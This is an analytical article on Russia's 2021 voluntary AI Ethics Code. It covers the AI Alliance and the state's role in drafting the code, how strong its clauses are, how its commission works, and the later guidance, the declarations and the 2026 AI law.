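# Russia's 2021 AI Ethics Code and the AI Alliance

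## The AI Alliance and how the code was written

The Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary set of principles for anyone in Russia who develops, supplies, uses or oversees AI systems. Companies, universities and research institutes signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies known in English as AI Alliance Russia, wrote the code with two government bodies and still maintains it. According to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, the code's own website, the code is non-binding and covers only civil developments, not military AI.

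Lawyers call a text like this soft law, meaning written rules that no court or regulator enforces. Organisations follow such rules for their reputation, or because they expect the state to make some of the rules binding later.

### The six founders

Six organisations founded the Alliance in November 2019: Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which now trades as Sber; Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine; Mail.ru Group (now VK), which owned social networks, games and online shops; the mobile operator MTS; the oil producer Gazprom Neft; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, which invests state money in companies alongside private and foreign investors.

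Three of the alliance's six founding members are under state control. bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) and EWDN, a news service on technology in the region, both described Sberbank as state-controlled, and EWDN called the Russian Direct Investment Fund a sovereign fund. Gazprom Neft is a subsidiary of Gazprom, the majority state-owned gas company. The other three, Yandex, Mail.ru Group and MTS, were listed companies with private shareholders.

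The AI Alliance was probably founded on Saturday 9 November, the only date that fits three reports from the time. *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, from the state news agency TASS, shows that Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, was still speaking of the agreement in the future tense on Friday. He was at AI Journey, the annual AI conference that Sberbank organises. On Sunday, TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* reported that the companies had signed. EWDN puts the signing on Saturday, the day President Vladimir Putin addressed the conference.

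The founders' agreement was fairly loose. According to EWDN, they did not create a legal entity and could run projects through joint companies, investment funds or partnerships with the state. They planned to build AI components together, test new products, train staff, agree on common principles for using data and help write new regulation. Companies of any size could join. The founders did not intend to ask for money from the state budget, but the government was involved from the start. Gref named Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as the Alliance's partner and the Ministry of Economic Development as the ministry in charge.

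A month earlier, on 10 October 2019, Putin had approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. His decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) also ordered a federal project (a state spending programme) for AI, with money in each year's budget. According to the conference report by Invest in Regions, Gref presented the Alliance as a way for companies to help carry out the strategy.

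Sberbank, one of the alliance's founders, was already writing state AI policy before drafting of the ethics code began. The Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced an AI subcommittee co-chaired by the economy minister and Sberbank's Gref. CNA (2020), an American research organisation that follows Russian AI, reported that Sberbank also drafted the federal project. The bank first proposed 120 billion rubles, and the government approved 36.3 billion for 2021 to 2024.

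### From agreement to association

By the end of 2020 the Alliance had become a registered association. AI Alliance Russia's *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020), a press release of 1 December, describes the first meeting of its council after registration, with heads and senior managers of all six founders present and Kirill Bulatov as director. The meeting dealt mostly with education and promotion: a contest for schoolchildren, a library of more than 40 AI projects that members considered proven, and proposals for university courses based on a review of over 600 existing programmes. Regulation was also on the agenda. The Alliance stated its mission as technological leadership for Russia and for its member companies.

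Companies in heavy industry and agriculture joined later. When the Alliance set up a Science Council in February 2024, Skoltech (2024), a Moscow technology institute with three scientists on the council, gave a partial list of the Alliance's members. The list included five of the founders, along with the property developer Samolet, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the food producer Rusagro, the petrochemicals company Sibur and the steelmaker Severstal. MTS was not on the list, but AI Alliance Russia features an executive of MTS's AI subsidiary among the Alliance's "leaders" on its website. In 2026, T-Technologies, the group behind T-Bank, was also a member.

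Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sber's management board, chairs the Alliance's Supervisory Board. In March 2025 the Supervisory Board appointed Valeria Vorobyova as the Alliance's director. She came to the companies' association from the Ministry of Economic Development, where since 2022 she had run the department responsible for the national AI strategy and the federal project.

The Science Council, which sits under the board, represents researchers. Its first chairman was Alexander Krainov of Yandex. Six industry clubs develop common approaches in finance, agribusiness, transport, telecoms, healthcare and construction, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026). A separate commission deals with the ethics code.

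### The president's request

Putin raised the idea of the code at AI Journey on 9 November 2019, a year before the December 2020 date to which officials and the press usually trace it. TASS reported, in *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*, that he suggested companies and the professional community think about drawing up moral rules for dealings between humans and AI. The Alliance's founders signed their agreement that day, so the Alliance and the idea of the code date from the same conference, and very probably the same day.

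Putin returned to the subject on 4 December 2020, at the next AI Journey. He argued, in remarks reprinted by CNA, that AI should come under the legal and moral standards that people already apply elsewhere, and that the country should think about the risks in advance. According to CNA's summary of the speech, he also discussed the importance of a "moral-ethical code". According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, Putin wanted a code internal to the field, and he wanted business and the professional community to help form its principles. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later put the request more strongly, saying that the president had "entrusted" the AI community with the job, as HSE University reported.

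### Drafting and hearings

The code was drafted in 2021. According to HSE University, a large Moscow university whose experts took part, the work was done at the Alliance's headquarters, and the main partners were the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center for the Government. The Analytical Center is a state research body that advises ministers. In July 2021, before the autumn hearings, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin created an AI centre inside it to help carry out the federal project, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021).

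Sber, Yandex and the software company ABBYY already applied their own ethical principles before the national code, according to *Искусственный интеллект* (2021), from Год науки и технологий, a digest for Russia's official Year of Science and Technology. Kommersant (2021), a business newspaper, also counted three companies with such rules. Two of the six founders, Sber and Yandex, could therefore bring their own texts to the drafting. It is unclear how much of that wording survived, but Vedyakhin said at the signing that Sberbank had "considerably contributed". HSE, a university, names Ruslan Ibragimov, its director of legal research, among those who worked on the document.

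Several official and semi-official bodies then discussed a draft. The Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, held a round table, which AI Alliance Russia reported on 16 September in *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021). The Civic Chamber, an advisory body that the state set up to represent civil society, held a discussion attended by IT companies, state authorities, research institutions and public figures, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*. Sessions also took place at Digital Economy, a non-profit that links technology companies with the government.

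Chernyshenko put the number of experts involved at about 500, though this figure doesn't show what they changed. *Discussions on artificial intelligence ethics development tracks by key groups of actors*, from MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, describes a year of preparation and a search for compromise between the state, the academic community and business. It does not list people affected by AI decisions, such as patients, borrowers or job applicants, as a separate group. The Civic Chamber was the obvious place for them, but its guest list leaned towards companies and officials.

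### The signing

The signing ceremony took place on 26 October 2021 at TASS's premises in Moscow, during a forum titled "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". The most senior officials there were Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in the Presidential Administration. The speakers included Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the presidential office for information technology, senior figures from MTS, Yandex, Sber and the security company InfoWatch, and the film director Fyodor Bondarchuk. The signatories used Gosklyuch, the state's mobile electronic signature, which had not been used to sign an agreement before.

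Published lists of the first signatories overlap without matching. All six founders signed. TASS adds:

- Skolkovo, the foundation behind a technology park near Moscow
- Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms operator
- Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation
- InfoWatch
- Cian, a property listings platform

HSE University's list also includes several research and educational organisations: HSE itself, Innopolis University, ITMO, MIPT, MGIMO, the Sirius Educational Centre, the Kurchatov Institute (a state research centre best known for nuclear physics) and ISP RAS, the Academy of Sciences' institute for system programming. ICT.Moscow's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) adds Skoltech, bringing the total across the lists to twenty. Some of these organisations, like Yandex and Sber, sell AI to millions of people, while others mainly study or teach it.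 Many depend on the state for funding or management.

### How far it is an industry code

The Alliance says the purpose of the code is public trust. At the signing, Vedyakhin described a common mission "to build trust in the AI technology" and said more trust would help the country's AI industry grow. Anatoly Braverman of the Russian Direct Investment Fund spoke similarly of helping engineers, users and investors succeed. Matveeva expected the code to give Russian developers more confidence in foreign markets.

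Polling was behind some of this. According to ITMO University, Chernyshenko cited a survey in which 48% of Russians trusted AI, a figure he considered quite high. The Year of Science digest cites it alongside two foreign surveys. In one, 72% of respondents in five Western countries distrusted AI; in the other, which covered 26 countries, 65% named a clear ethical framework as a key factor in trust. Because the questions differed, the surveys cannot show that Russians trust AI more than other people do, let alone that a code would change the Russian figure. They do explain why companies with products to sell wanted a code. But trust is a matter of opinion, so people might come to trust AI more without any change in the systems.

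The government also wanted to increase confidence in AI. The federal project that Sberbank drafted included 300 million rubles for a campaign to do this, with a target audience of at least 32 million people by 2024. It also provided for public discussion of AI ethics. TASS reported that the code itself would become part of the federal project, which suggests that it was not a purely private document.

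Accounts differ on who wrote the code. The Alliance's own release describes the Alliance as the developer, with "support" from the Presidential Administration, the Analytical Center and the ministry. TASS lists the Alliance, the Analytical Center and the ministry as joint authors. In the US, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia Issue 25* reported in its headline that the government's Analytical Center had released an AI ethics code, though its text credits all three with preparing it. Most of the Russian accounts come from organisations that helped write the code or signed it, and TASS is a state agency that hosted the event, so none of them has much reason to discuss who overruled whom.

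There is still a fair case for calling it an "industry code." Putin asked for rules from within the field. Two of the Alliance's founders had written their own rules before the drafting began, and the companies' association hosted the work and runs the code today. Joining is voluntary. The Kremlin and the companies also influenced each other. Sberbank contributed to the federal project, and the Alliance more recently helped prepare an AI bill.

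The code that the signatories adopted in October 2021 is probably better described as state-commissioned than as an industry code. "Industry code" describes who administers it but understates the government's involvement. Companies usually write industry codes for themselves, often to keep the state at a distance. Here the president proposed the text, a ministry and a government research centre helped to write it, and half of the Alliance's founding companies were under state control. Its intended readers include the government as well as business. The Alliance and the government have remained close since. Interfax reported that, in a later list of instructions, Putin gave the Alliance deadlines for proposing measures to support AI projects and specialists, much as he might instruct a ministry.

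## What the code asks and how far it binds

The code has 23 clauses of principle under six headings, followed by nine clauses on how organisations join and apply it. The English version, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, defines "AI actors" to include developers, data suppliers, customers, operators, evaluators and the officials who write AI rules. Foreign companies also count if their systems run in Russia or affect people there.

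In shortened form, the six headings are:

1. The main priority of AI development is to protect people's interests and rights.
2. Those who create and use AI need to be conscious of their responsibility.
3. Humans always answer for the consequences of using AI.
4. AI should serve its intended purpose and go where it will benefit people.
5. The interests of developing AI come before the interests of competition.
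6. Information about AI's capabilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible.

Most of this could appear in any country's AI code, but parts of the section on competition read more like industrial policy than ethics. Along with clauses on comparing systems fairly and warning other developers about critical vulnerabilities, it includes clauses on building a "national school" of AI development and attracting Russian private investors.

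### Must, should and encouraged

The clauses differ a lot in strength. The table sorts the main ones by the verb in the English text and gives the verb in the Russian original.

| Clause | Subject | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Obeying Russian law | must | должны |
| 2.6 | Obeying personal data law | must | должны |
| 4.1 | Using a system for its stated purpose | must | должны |
| 1.4 | Checking for intentional discrimination | should | должны |
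| 2.4 | Not using AI to cause harm | should | должны |
| 3.1 | Human supervision | should | следует |
| 1.5 | Assessing risks | encouraged | рекомендуется |
| 2.5 | Telling users they face an AI system | encouraged | рекомендуется |
| 6.1 | Giving users credible information | encouraged | рекомендуется |
| 2.8 | Voluntary certification | can | могут |

The difference between "must" and "should" in the English translation is largely the translator's choice. The Russian text from AI Alliance Russia uses the same verb, "должны", for both, and a milder verb, closer to "ought to", for human supervision. The real distinction in the original is between duties and recommendations ("рекомендуется"), but even the duties are weakly binding, because signatories agree only to follow the code's "recommendations".

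The code mostly uses its firmest wording for duties that companies already had under Russian law before they signed, including those in the law on personal data. Clause 4.1 is an exception, because a duty to keep a system to its stated purpose goes beyond a general duty to obey the law.

The code's wording is usually softer where it asks for something new. It recommends telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but only when the system affects their rights or critical areas of their lives. It also recommends, rather than mandates, risk assessment. For critical applications, it welcomes an outside assessor "in special cases", provided that the assessment does not harm the system's performance or security and that the developer's trade secrets stay protected. A developer could probably use these conditions to refuse an assessor.

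The clauses on supervision and harm are also qualified. The supervision a system needs depends on its purpose, and people should be able to cancel its socially or legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". Clause 2.4 rules out any system capable of "purposefully" causing harm, so it doesn't cover accidental harm. Clause 2.3 partly fills that gap by calling on AI actors to take measures against morally unacceptable consequences that they can reasonably foresee.

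### State control of "strong" AI

Clause 2.9 is the code's only provision on very advanced AI. Its title refers to recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could design a better version of itself, which could then design a better one still. The body of the clause, however, covers only universal or "strong" AI, a common term for systems that could handle any intellectual task a human can. AI actors are to cooperate in identifying and checking possible ways of creating such systems, and in preventing the threats they pose. The last sentence puts the use of "strong" AI under state control.

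That sentence goes further than anything else in the code, but it has little substance. It covers only the use of "strong" systems, so a company could train one without breaching it. It names no agency and gives no test for deciding when a system is "strong", and a voluntary code cannot give the state new powers. The sentence probably works best as a political signal that the companies accept, in advance, state control of this technology if it arrives.

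### A bank's credit model

How clause 1.4, on discrimination, applies depends heavily on its exact wording. Suppose a bank trains a credit model on its past loans, and the model scores applicants under 25 lower than older applicants with similar incomes.

Under the clause, the bank should verify that its data and algorithms do not intentionally discriminate. The model learned from repayment records to give young people lower scores, and nobody at the bank designed it to do this. The lower scores are therefore not intentional, and the bank can meet this duty even if the model is unfair to young people who would have repaid.

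The clause also recommends methods and software that detect and prevent discrimination on listed grounds, including age. This part does not mention intent. A careful bank would test its model, find the gap and consider whether to correct it, but a bank that skipped the test would only have ignored a recommendation.

If the bank turned the pattern into a published rule that applicants under 25 need a guarantor, the code would not count the rule as discrimination. A bracketed exemption at the end of the clause covers rules that an AI actor has explicitly declared for different groups of users. The bank would not have to justify the rule, and the code does not specify where or to whom the bank must declare it.

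Some exemption of this kind is sensible, since few people would object to banks offering student accounts or discounts for pensioners. But this exemption applies to the whole list of grounds, which includes race, nationality, religion and political views. Other law may forbid an openly declared rule on those grounds, and clause 1.3 would then require the bank to obey that law, but clause 1.4 would add nothing. Clause 1.4 still applies mainly to banks that discriminate deliberately and in secret.

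Other clauses give the rejected applicant some help. The bank remains responsible for what its model does, and a person should be able to overturn the decision where that is reasonable. The central bank has also added its own code for the financial market. According to *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Nurmukhametov, Vasilenok and Ivanov, 2025), this code makes fairness one of five principles and, unlike the general code, lists measures for carrying out each of them.

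### What joining commits a company to

Even for organisations that choose to join, the code contains no fines, no complaints procedure and no rule for expelling a signatory. It tasks the commission with considering applications and keeping the register, but gives it no power to investigate. Olga Savvina (2025) of RUDN University in Moscow points out in *Ethical codes of AI development and use* that morality, unlike law, carries no sanctions, so she expects people to break ethics codes more often than laws.

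The code also applies only to matters that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not already cover, so each new statute narrows it. For example, a 2023 law regulates recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees. According to *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), owners of websites and apps must disclose that they use such systems, publish a document explaining them, and give a name and an email address for legal notices. They must not use the technology in ways that violate people's rights. For recommender systems, these requirements replace the code's recommendation to tell users about an AI system and give them credible information about it.

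Users gain when a legal duty replaces one of the code's recommendations. But the code matters most where the state has not yet taken much interest. It never fully covered medical AI, because the government had already approved rules in 2020 for registering AI systems as medical products.

The code does offer one possible way to encourage compliance. Under its clause on joining, membership and compliance "may be taken into account" when someone provides support to an AI actor or deals with it in other ways. A ministry could favour signatories when it awards grants, for instance, or a company could ask its suppliers to sign, but the clause requires neither. Neznamov and colleagues, who review Russian AI policy in detail, give no example of a grant, tender or contract that depended on the code. They do report that the revised national strategy makes some subsidies conditional on introducing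 AI, so the state is willing to attach conditions to its money, but this condition does not cover ethical use.

Certification could also give the code some weight. Clause 2.8 allows AI actors to set up voluntary schemes to certify that systems comply with the law and the code, and to label those that pass. Russia has no compulsory certification for AI in general, according to Neznamov and colleagues, but the federal standards agency has registered a voluntary scheme called Intellimetrics, the first to cover several industries. It uses national technical standards to test whether algorithms perform as advertised and suit a particular setting. A biased credit model could perform as advertised, so passing would be little evidence that a system follows most of the code's principles.

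### The international version

The international version from AI Alliance Russia keeps the six headings and nearly all the clauses, but removes most of what ties the code to Russia. It refers to "national legislation" instead of the legislation of the Russian Federation. It drops the references to national priorities and the list of Russian strategies on AI and national security that the original takes into account. It also changes the "national school" of AI development to an international one and no longer specifies that investors be Russian.

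A few changes are less predictable. "Strong" AI becomes "general" AI, but its use remains under the control of "the state", presumably the signatory's own. A purposefully harmful system is "prohibited" in this version and "unacceptable" in the other English text, although both translate the same Russian word. This version also leaves blank the name of the organisation that runs the commission, which suggests the Alliance meant the document partly as a template for other countries to adopt with their own commissions.

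### War and human rights

Savvina compared the Russian code with three international documents: the Asilomar AI Principles from a 2017 conference in California, the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. She mainly objects that such texts promise benefits for all humanity but avoid the subject of war. She argues that armies already use AI in combat, citing SMASH, an Israeli aiming system for small arms that tracks a target and fires when a hit is most likely. She thinks a code should be achievable in the world it claims to regulate, and compares the idea of all humanity benefiting to fantasy.

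She partly excuses the Russian code because it is the only one of the four that openly limits itself to civil uses. This seriously narrows its scope, she writes, but at least acknowledges that military AI exists. Stating the exclusion is more candid than not mentioning military AI, but the exclusion is broad. The recommendations cover only systems used "exclusively" for civil purposes, so on a literal reading an image-recognition model that a company sells to both farmers and the army falls entirely outside the code.

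The code does refer to human rights, though Savvina also writes that it does not mention them as such, only human autonomy and free will. Clause 1.1 treats people's rights and freedoms as the highest value, and clauses 1.5 and 2.5 both contain the phrase "human rights" in the Russian original. Her remark is fairer if she means that the code lists no particular rights and names no human rights treaty, referring only in general terms to treaties that Russia has ratified.

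The Russian text mentions national priorities twice, in a passage on decisions that are significant for society and in another on encouraging safe and ethical AI. Her description of the code as concerned with universal values more than national priorities therefore fits the international version better.

### The 2026 AI law

Russia had no general AI law when companies signed the code in 2021, but it now has a narrow one. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported that Putin had signed the law and that its text appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July 2026. The main provisions took effect on 1 September.

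The bill's scope narrowed considerably before it was adopted. A draft of 18 March covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems throughout Russia, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). It had separate duties for model developers, system operators, service owners and users. The law firm KKMP explained that a company that merely built an interface on someone else's model would have counted as an operator. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the presidential council on civil legislation had criticized the original draft, and described the adopted text as mainly an incentive for developers. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) noted that the final version concentrates on large foundation models instead of the entire AI market.

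These are models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They must also perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) names Sber's GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. The bank's credit model would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because it does only one job. The code would still apply to it, along with any relevant banking and data law.

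The law's 13 articles create two favoured categories of model. A Russian company must develop a "sovereign" model entirely by itself, while a "national" model may include foreign components under an open licence. Both must process users' queries in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In return, their developers can receive state support. From 1 March 2027 the government can also designate areas where only these models may be used, most likely starting with state information systems. Some existing systems will have until September 2032 to comply.

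The code's one means of influence could have mattered here, because the state was deciding which AI developers deserve support. Membership of the code is not among the conditions that Thotahewage and Tarasenko list, and neither their summary nor the parliament's own report of the vote, the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), mentions the code. The newspaper Izvestia (2026) wrote in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* that the law sets "norms of ethics", but this may only mean the requirement about traditional values. The law probably gives the code no formal role, though it may mention the code in passing.

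The law also does little to strengthen the code's softer clauses. The person using the model has a right to label AI-made content but no duty to do so, so the law is hardly stricter than the code on openness towards the public. Thotahewage and Tarasenko also describe no special regime for the "strong" AI of clause 2.9.

More rules may follow. The Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the statute a framework, left the detailed regulations to the government and promised that parliament would revisit the main provisions before the end of 2026.

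### The argument over soft rules

Neznamov and colleagues make the fullest case for the Alliance's approach. All three work at Sberbank, so they are not neutral. They favour a mix of statutes, ethical rules and technical standards, because AI changes quickly and regulation has to leave room for innovation while protecting the public. They believe many countries are wary of a single universal law like the European Union's AI Act and prefer something more flexible. They also cite surveys in which the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This may mean that the light approach suits developers, but it also weakens the case for keeping rules soft, since most developers did not feel held back by existing rules.

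The obvious objection is that companies use soft rules to put off binding ones. A code lets them point to their own restraint while they influence any later law. The first general AI law came nearly five years after the code was signed, and by then it had lost its duties for most of the market. In July 2026, AI Alliance Russia described its role in drafting the bill as "key" and said it had presented a consolidated position for business. It added that the heads of its member companies sit on the presidential AI task force and lead important working groups there.

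Still, none of this shows that the code caused the delay. The state legislated when it wanted to, regulating recommender systems in 2023 and in 2024 requiring companies that test AI under special legal regimes to insure themselves against harm to people and property. Both companies and the presidential council on civil legislation objected to the broader AI bill. The government also has its own reasons to regulate lightly, since it wants the industry to grow. If companies did weaken the 2026 law, they more likely did so through their seats on the task force and their part in the drafting than through the code, which any new statute overrides.

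## The commission, its guidance and the later declarations

The Alliance set up the commission in 2022 to administer the code. The commission's rules, in AI Alliance Russia's edition of 20 May 2022, give it more power than the code does. It can ask signatories for information, judge whether they comply and propose removing them from the register.

### Who sits on the commission

Signatories' ethics officers elect the commission's chairman and members for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election. Members must represent signatories, and companies must be balanced against research and public organisations. The commission meets at least once a quarter and decides by simple majority. It can admit non-voting outside observers.

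In July 2024 the officers re-elected Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank as chairman, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation* (2024). Neznamov, who co-wrote the defence of soft rules described earlier, heads the bank's Center for Human-Centered AI and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Republic (2026) reported that Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel because it objected to him.

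In April 2026 the code's website, run by AI Alliance Russia, listed 23 people on the commission:

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 4 | Sberbank, Yandex, MTS, VimpelCom |
| Smaller technology and medical companies | 5 | INSEK, Newdiamed, FtisisBioMed, LANIT-TERKOM, Globus IT |
| Industry and professional associations | 4 | AI Alliance, RUSSOFT, Internet Video Association, Russian Bar |
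| Universities | 6 | MGIMO, HSE, ITMO, St. Petersburg State, Neymark, Financial University |
| State bodies and other non-profits | 4 | Analytical Center for the Government, Skolkovo, a Moscow health department centre, Center for Global IT Cooperation |

Three of the Alliance's six founders have a seat, and the Alliance itself provides the secretariat. Nobody on the list represents consumers, patients or employees, partly because only signatories can supply members. But observers can come from anywhere, and the one observer listed works for the government's Analytical Center.

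The commission has seven working groups. Three deal with the code in general, covering risk assessment, best practices and its effectiveness. The other four deal with medicine, education, justice and journalism.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can use a form on the code's website to ask the commission a question or report an unethical use of AI. The commission promises to review each message and reply. Its rules set no deadline or procedure for complaints, so how it handles them depends on its general powers.

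If the young applicant whom the bank's credit model rejected complained to the commission, the commission could ask the bank's ethics officer about the model, and the officer should answer unless the information is confidential. If the officer repeatedly withheld information without good reason, the secretariat could ask the bank to appoint someone else. If the commission found a breach, it could propose the bank's removal to an oversight council, which is meant to coordinate the state, business, experts and religious groups. The commission could not reverse the loan decision, fine the bank or award compensation.

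The applicant would get even less help with a complaint about the state, because the rules bar the commission from considering how government bodies, parliament, the courts, regulators or the central bank apply the code. Yet the code's definition of AI actors includes officials who write AI rules.

In April 2026, the code's website listed about 50 past events, roughly half of them signings. It listed no ruling against a signatory and no removal for a breach. The commission may have settled complaints privately, but the site gives no count of them.

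The commission publishes answers to common questions, including whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI. It answers that disclosure is desirable and builds trust, but should not be required everywhere, because in many situations it may be "unjustified" or the use of AI may already be obvious. The exception for obvious cases is sensible. The other is vaguer, and a company that did not want to disclose its chatbot could probably invoke it.

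### Self-driving cars

The commission changed its mind about self-driving cars within four months. Its guidance deals with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The developer of a self-driving car would have to make that choice in advance.

The first draft, which AI Alliance Russia published in September 2023, prioritised avoiding harm to people over preventing any other loss. If deaths were unavoidable, the algorithm should try to minimise their number, without ranking people by any characteristic. Of the signatories who voted, 62% supported the draft without changes. Another 35% wanted changes or opposed it, and the commission decided to do more research.

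In December, after interviews with Russian and foreign developers, the commission dropped the rule about minimising deaths. The new version, from AI Alliance Russia, advises developers not to build any ethical choice about harm into the system. Instead, they should set limits on speed, visibility and distance that allow the car to avoid hitting people in any conditions. The car should obey traffic rules unless it has to break one to prevent a collision.

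The commission concluded that the trolley problem does not exist in practice, but the people it interviewed did not all agree. Ilya Popov of ITMO University described a real version of it, in which a car must either hit a pedestrian or endanger its passenger by swerving. The truck maker KamAZ wanted the system to do everything possible to soften an unavoidable collision. SberAutoTech, Sber's self-driving company, thought it was too early to let algorithms weigh the risks of harm and choose how to minimise the consequences. The final recommendation repeats SberAutoTech's wording almost exactly.

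The commission is probably right that preventing accidents matters more than choosing between victims. But even a car that only brakes in its lane distributes risk among the people around it. Noah Goodall, whose research the commission summarises, considers this distribution the larger ethical problem, and the recommendations barely address it.

The guidance also seems to follow industry practice more than change it. The Russian company Evocargo said its autopilot usually tries to brake first rather than choose whom to hit. China's Baidu said its system does not distinguish between people by age or demographic group.

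### Transparency and digital imitations

AI Alliance Russia's guidance on transparency, in a November 2023 edition, is more practical. It recommends that developers publish the goal they trained a system for, the measure they optimised, the data and methods they used, and any known flaws. It also recommends that they publish error rates from their own tests and describe the cases where the system does worse than average.

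Developers should disclose more as a product reaches the market. Before launch, they should explain which uses they recommend and which they advise against, and provide results on public datasets, including disappointing ones, and comparisons with similar work by others. They should also give prospective customers evidence from earlier installations, although they may charge for this advice.

If tests showed that the credit model was less accurate for applicants under 25, a developer following the guidance would publish that finding, whether or not anyone had intended to discriminate.

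The commission considers three practices unethical: deliberately making flaws in the data or algorithms hard to find, hiding poor results on public datasets, and charging customers a penalty for leaving a contract after its first stage reveals serious safety risks or shows that the system does not suit them. Developers do not have to apply every recommendation, and they can withhold information that would reveal a trade secret.

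In 2024 the commission added recommendations on digital imitations of living, dead and invented people. According to a summary by AI Alliance Russia, these distinguish deepfakes from digital copies, doubles and personas. They call for transparency, respect for dignity and privacy, and consent to making and using a copy. The summary gives no rule on who may consent for the dead.

### The White Paper

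The commission collected 42 ethical questions in *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (AI Alliance Russia, 2024), which it presented at that year's AI Journey. The questions start with the trolley problem and later cover crime prediction, marking students' work, and whether an AI should publicly apologise if it offends someone. Neznamov was editor-in-chief, and Alexander Krainov of Yandex was scientific editor. The other two editors, one of them the commission's executive secretary, work at Neznamov's centre in Sberbank.

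The book proposes answers but does not present them as definitive, and it invites readers to disagree. This suits a book meant to start discussion, but it would be hard to use the book as the basis for a complaint against a signatory.

### The declaration on generative AI

Like the code, the declaration on generative AI began with the president. According to ITMO University, it followed a series of presidential orders issued after the AI Journey conference of 24 November 2023. The signatories adopted it on 13 March 2024 at the "Russia" exhibition. MTS's AI subsidiary, MTS AI, names nine of them: itself, Sber, Yandex, HSE University, Skoltech, Innopolis University, MIPT, ITMO and ISP RAS. In May 2026 the total was ten, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI*, so at most one more had joined in two years.

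The Russian text from AI Alliance Russia has 14 recommendations for developers, shortened here:

1. Make services safe and reliable, and prevent abuse and "incorrect" information.
2. Test services before launch, then monitor them and act on the results.
3. Form a team of experts from different fields to check output against moral norms and test the service's security.
4. Analyse reports of incorrect or illegal output and use them to improve the service.
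5. Tell users that a service uses generative AI, where this is possible and not obvious.
6. Label AI-made content, visibly or invisibly, where reasonable.
7. Take reasonable steps to make the service safe for everyone, including children, and warn users about errors.
8. Remind users not to create harmful content and that they are responsible for what they spread.
9. Publish terms of use, a link to the declaration, a way to report incorrect output and, for services with hidden labels, a tool to detect them.
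10. State who owns the rights to the output and any limits on its use.
11. Study the effects of generative AI across disciplines and reduce the harmful ones.
12. Respect the values and traditions of different peoples, cultures and religions.
13. Share experience with other developers and write joint ethical standards.
14. Announce new features and, where it matters to users, problems.

Another nine address users:

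1. Do not use generative AI to cause harm, break the law or deliberately create incorrect information.
2. Remember that the law punishes spreading illegal information even if AI made it.
3. Report incorrect output to the developer.
4. Do not use AI where the work should clearly be your own, as in exams, or where it could mislead others.
5. Know the legal and professional limits on using AI in your job.
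6. Supervise the technology, especially when children use it.
7. Remember that AI is only a tool in your hands.
8. If you use AI at work, explain the rules that apply in your field and organisation.
9. Treat AI as a source of information with limits.

The declaration uses "incorrect" information to mean more than factual mistakes, and its examples are content that breaks the law or offends generally accepted morality. Russian law bans "discrediting" the armed forces, so a chatbot that refused to criticise the war in Ukraine could be following the declaration.

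The declaration makes the code much more specific for generative AI. It adds testing before launch, continuous monitoring, labelling and a channel for reporting bad output. It also extends disclosure, which the code recommends only in sensitive cases, to any generative AI service where disclosure is possible and the use of AI is not obvious.

Anyone can check a chatbot's website for the terms of use, the link to the declaration and the reporting form. Most other points are harder to check because they depend on what is "reasonable" or on work inside the company. The declaration does not assign anyone to check any of these points.

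Surprisingly, none of the 14 points covers how developers should choose their training data or whose work they may use. Dmitry Markov, who signed for MTS AI, said that the quality of this data is very important for avoiding misinformation.

ITMO's rector, Vladimir Vasilyev, preferred recommendations like these to correcting mistakes later with bans. The 2026 AI law has left that approach in place for labelling.

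### Exports

A second declaration, from spring 2024, covers exports of civilian AI that is not on the government's list of controlled goods. The Alliance wrote it with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them*, which listed ten signatories in April 2026. The stated concern is that others could use Russian AI against Russia's interests.

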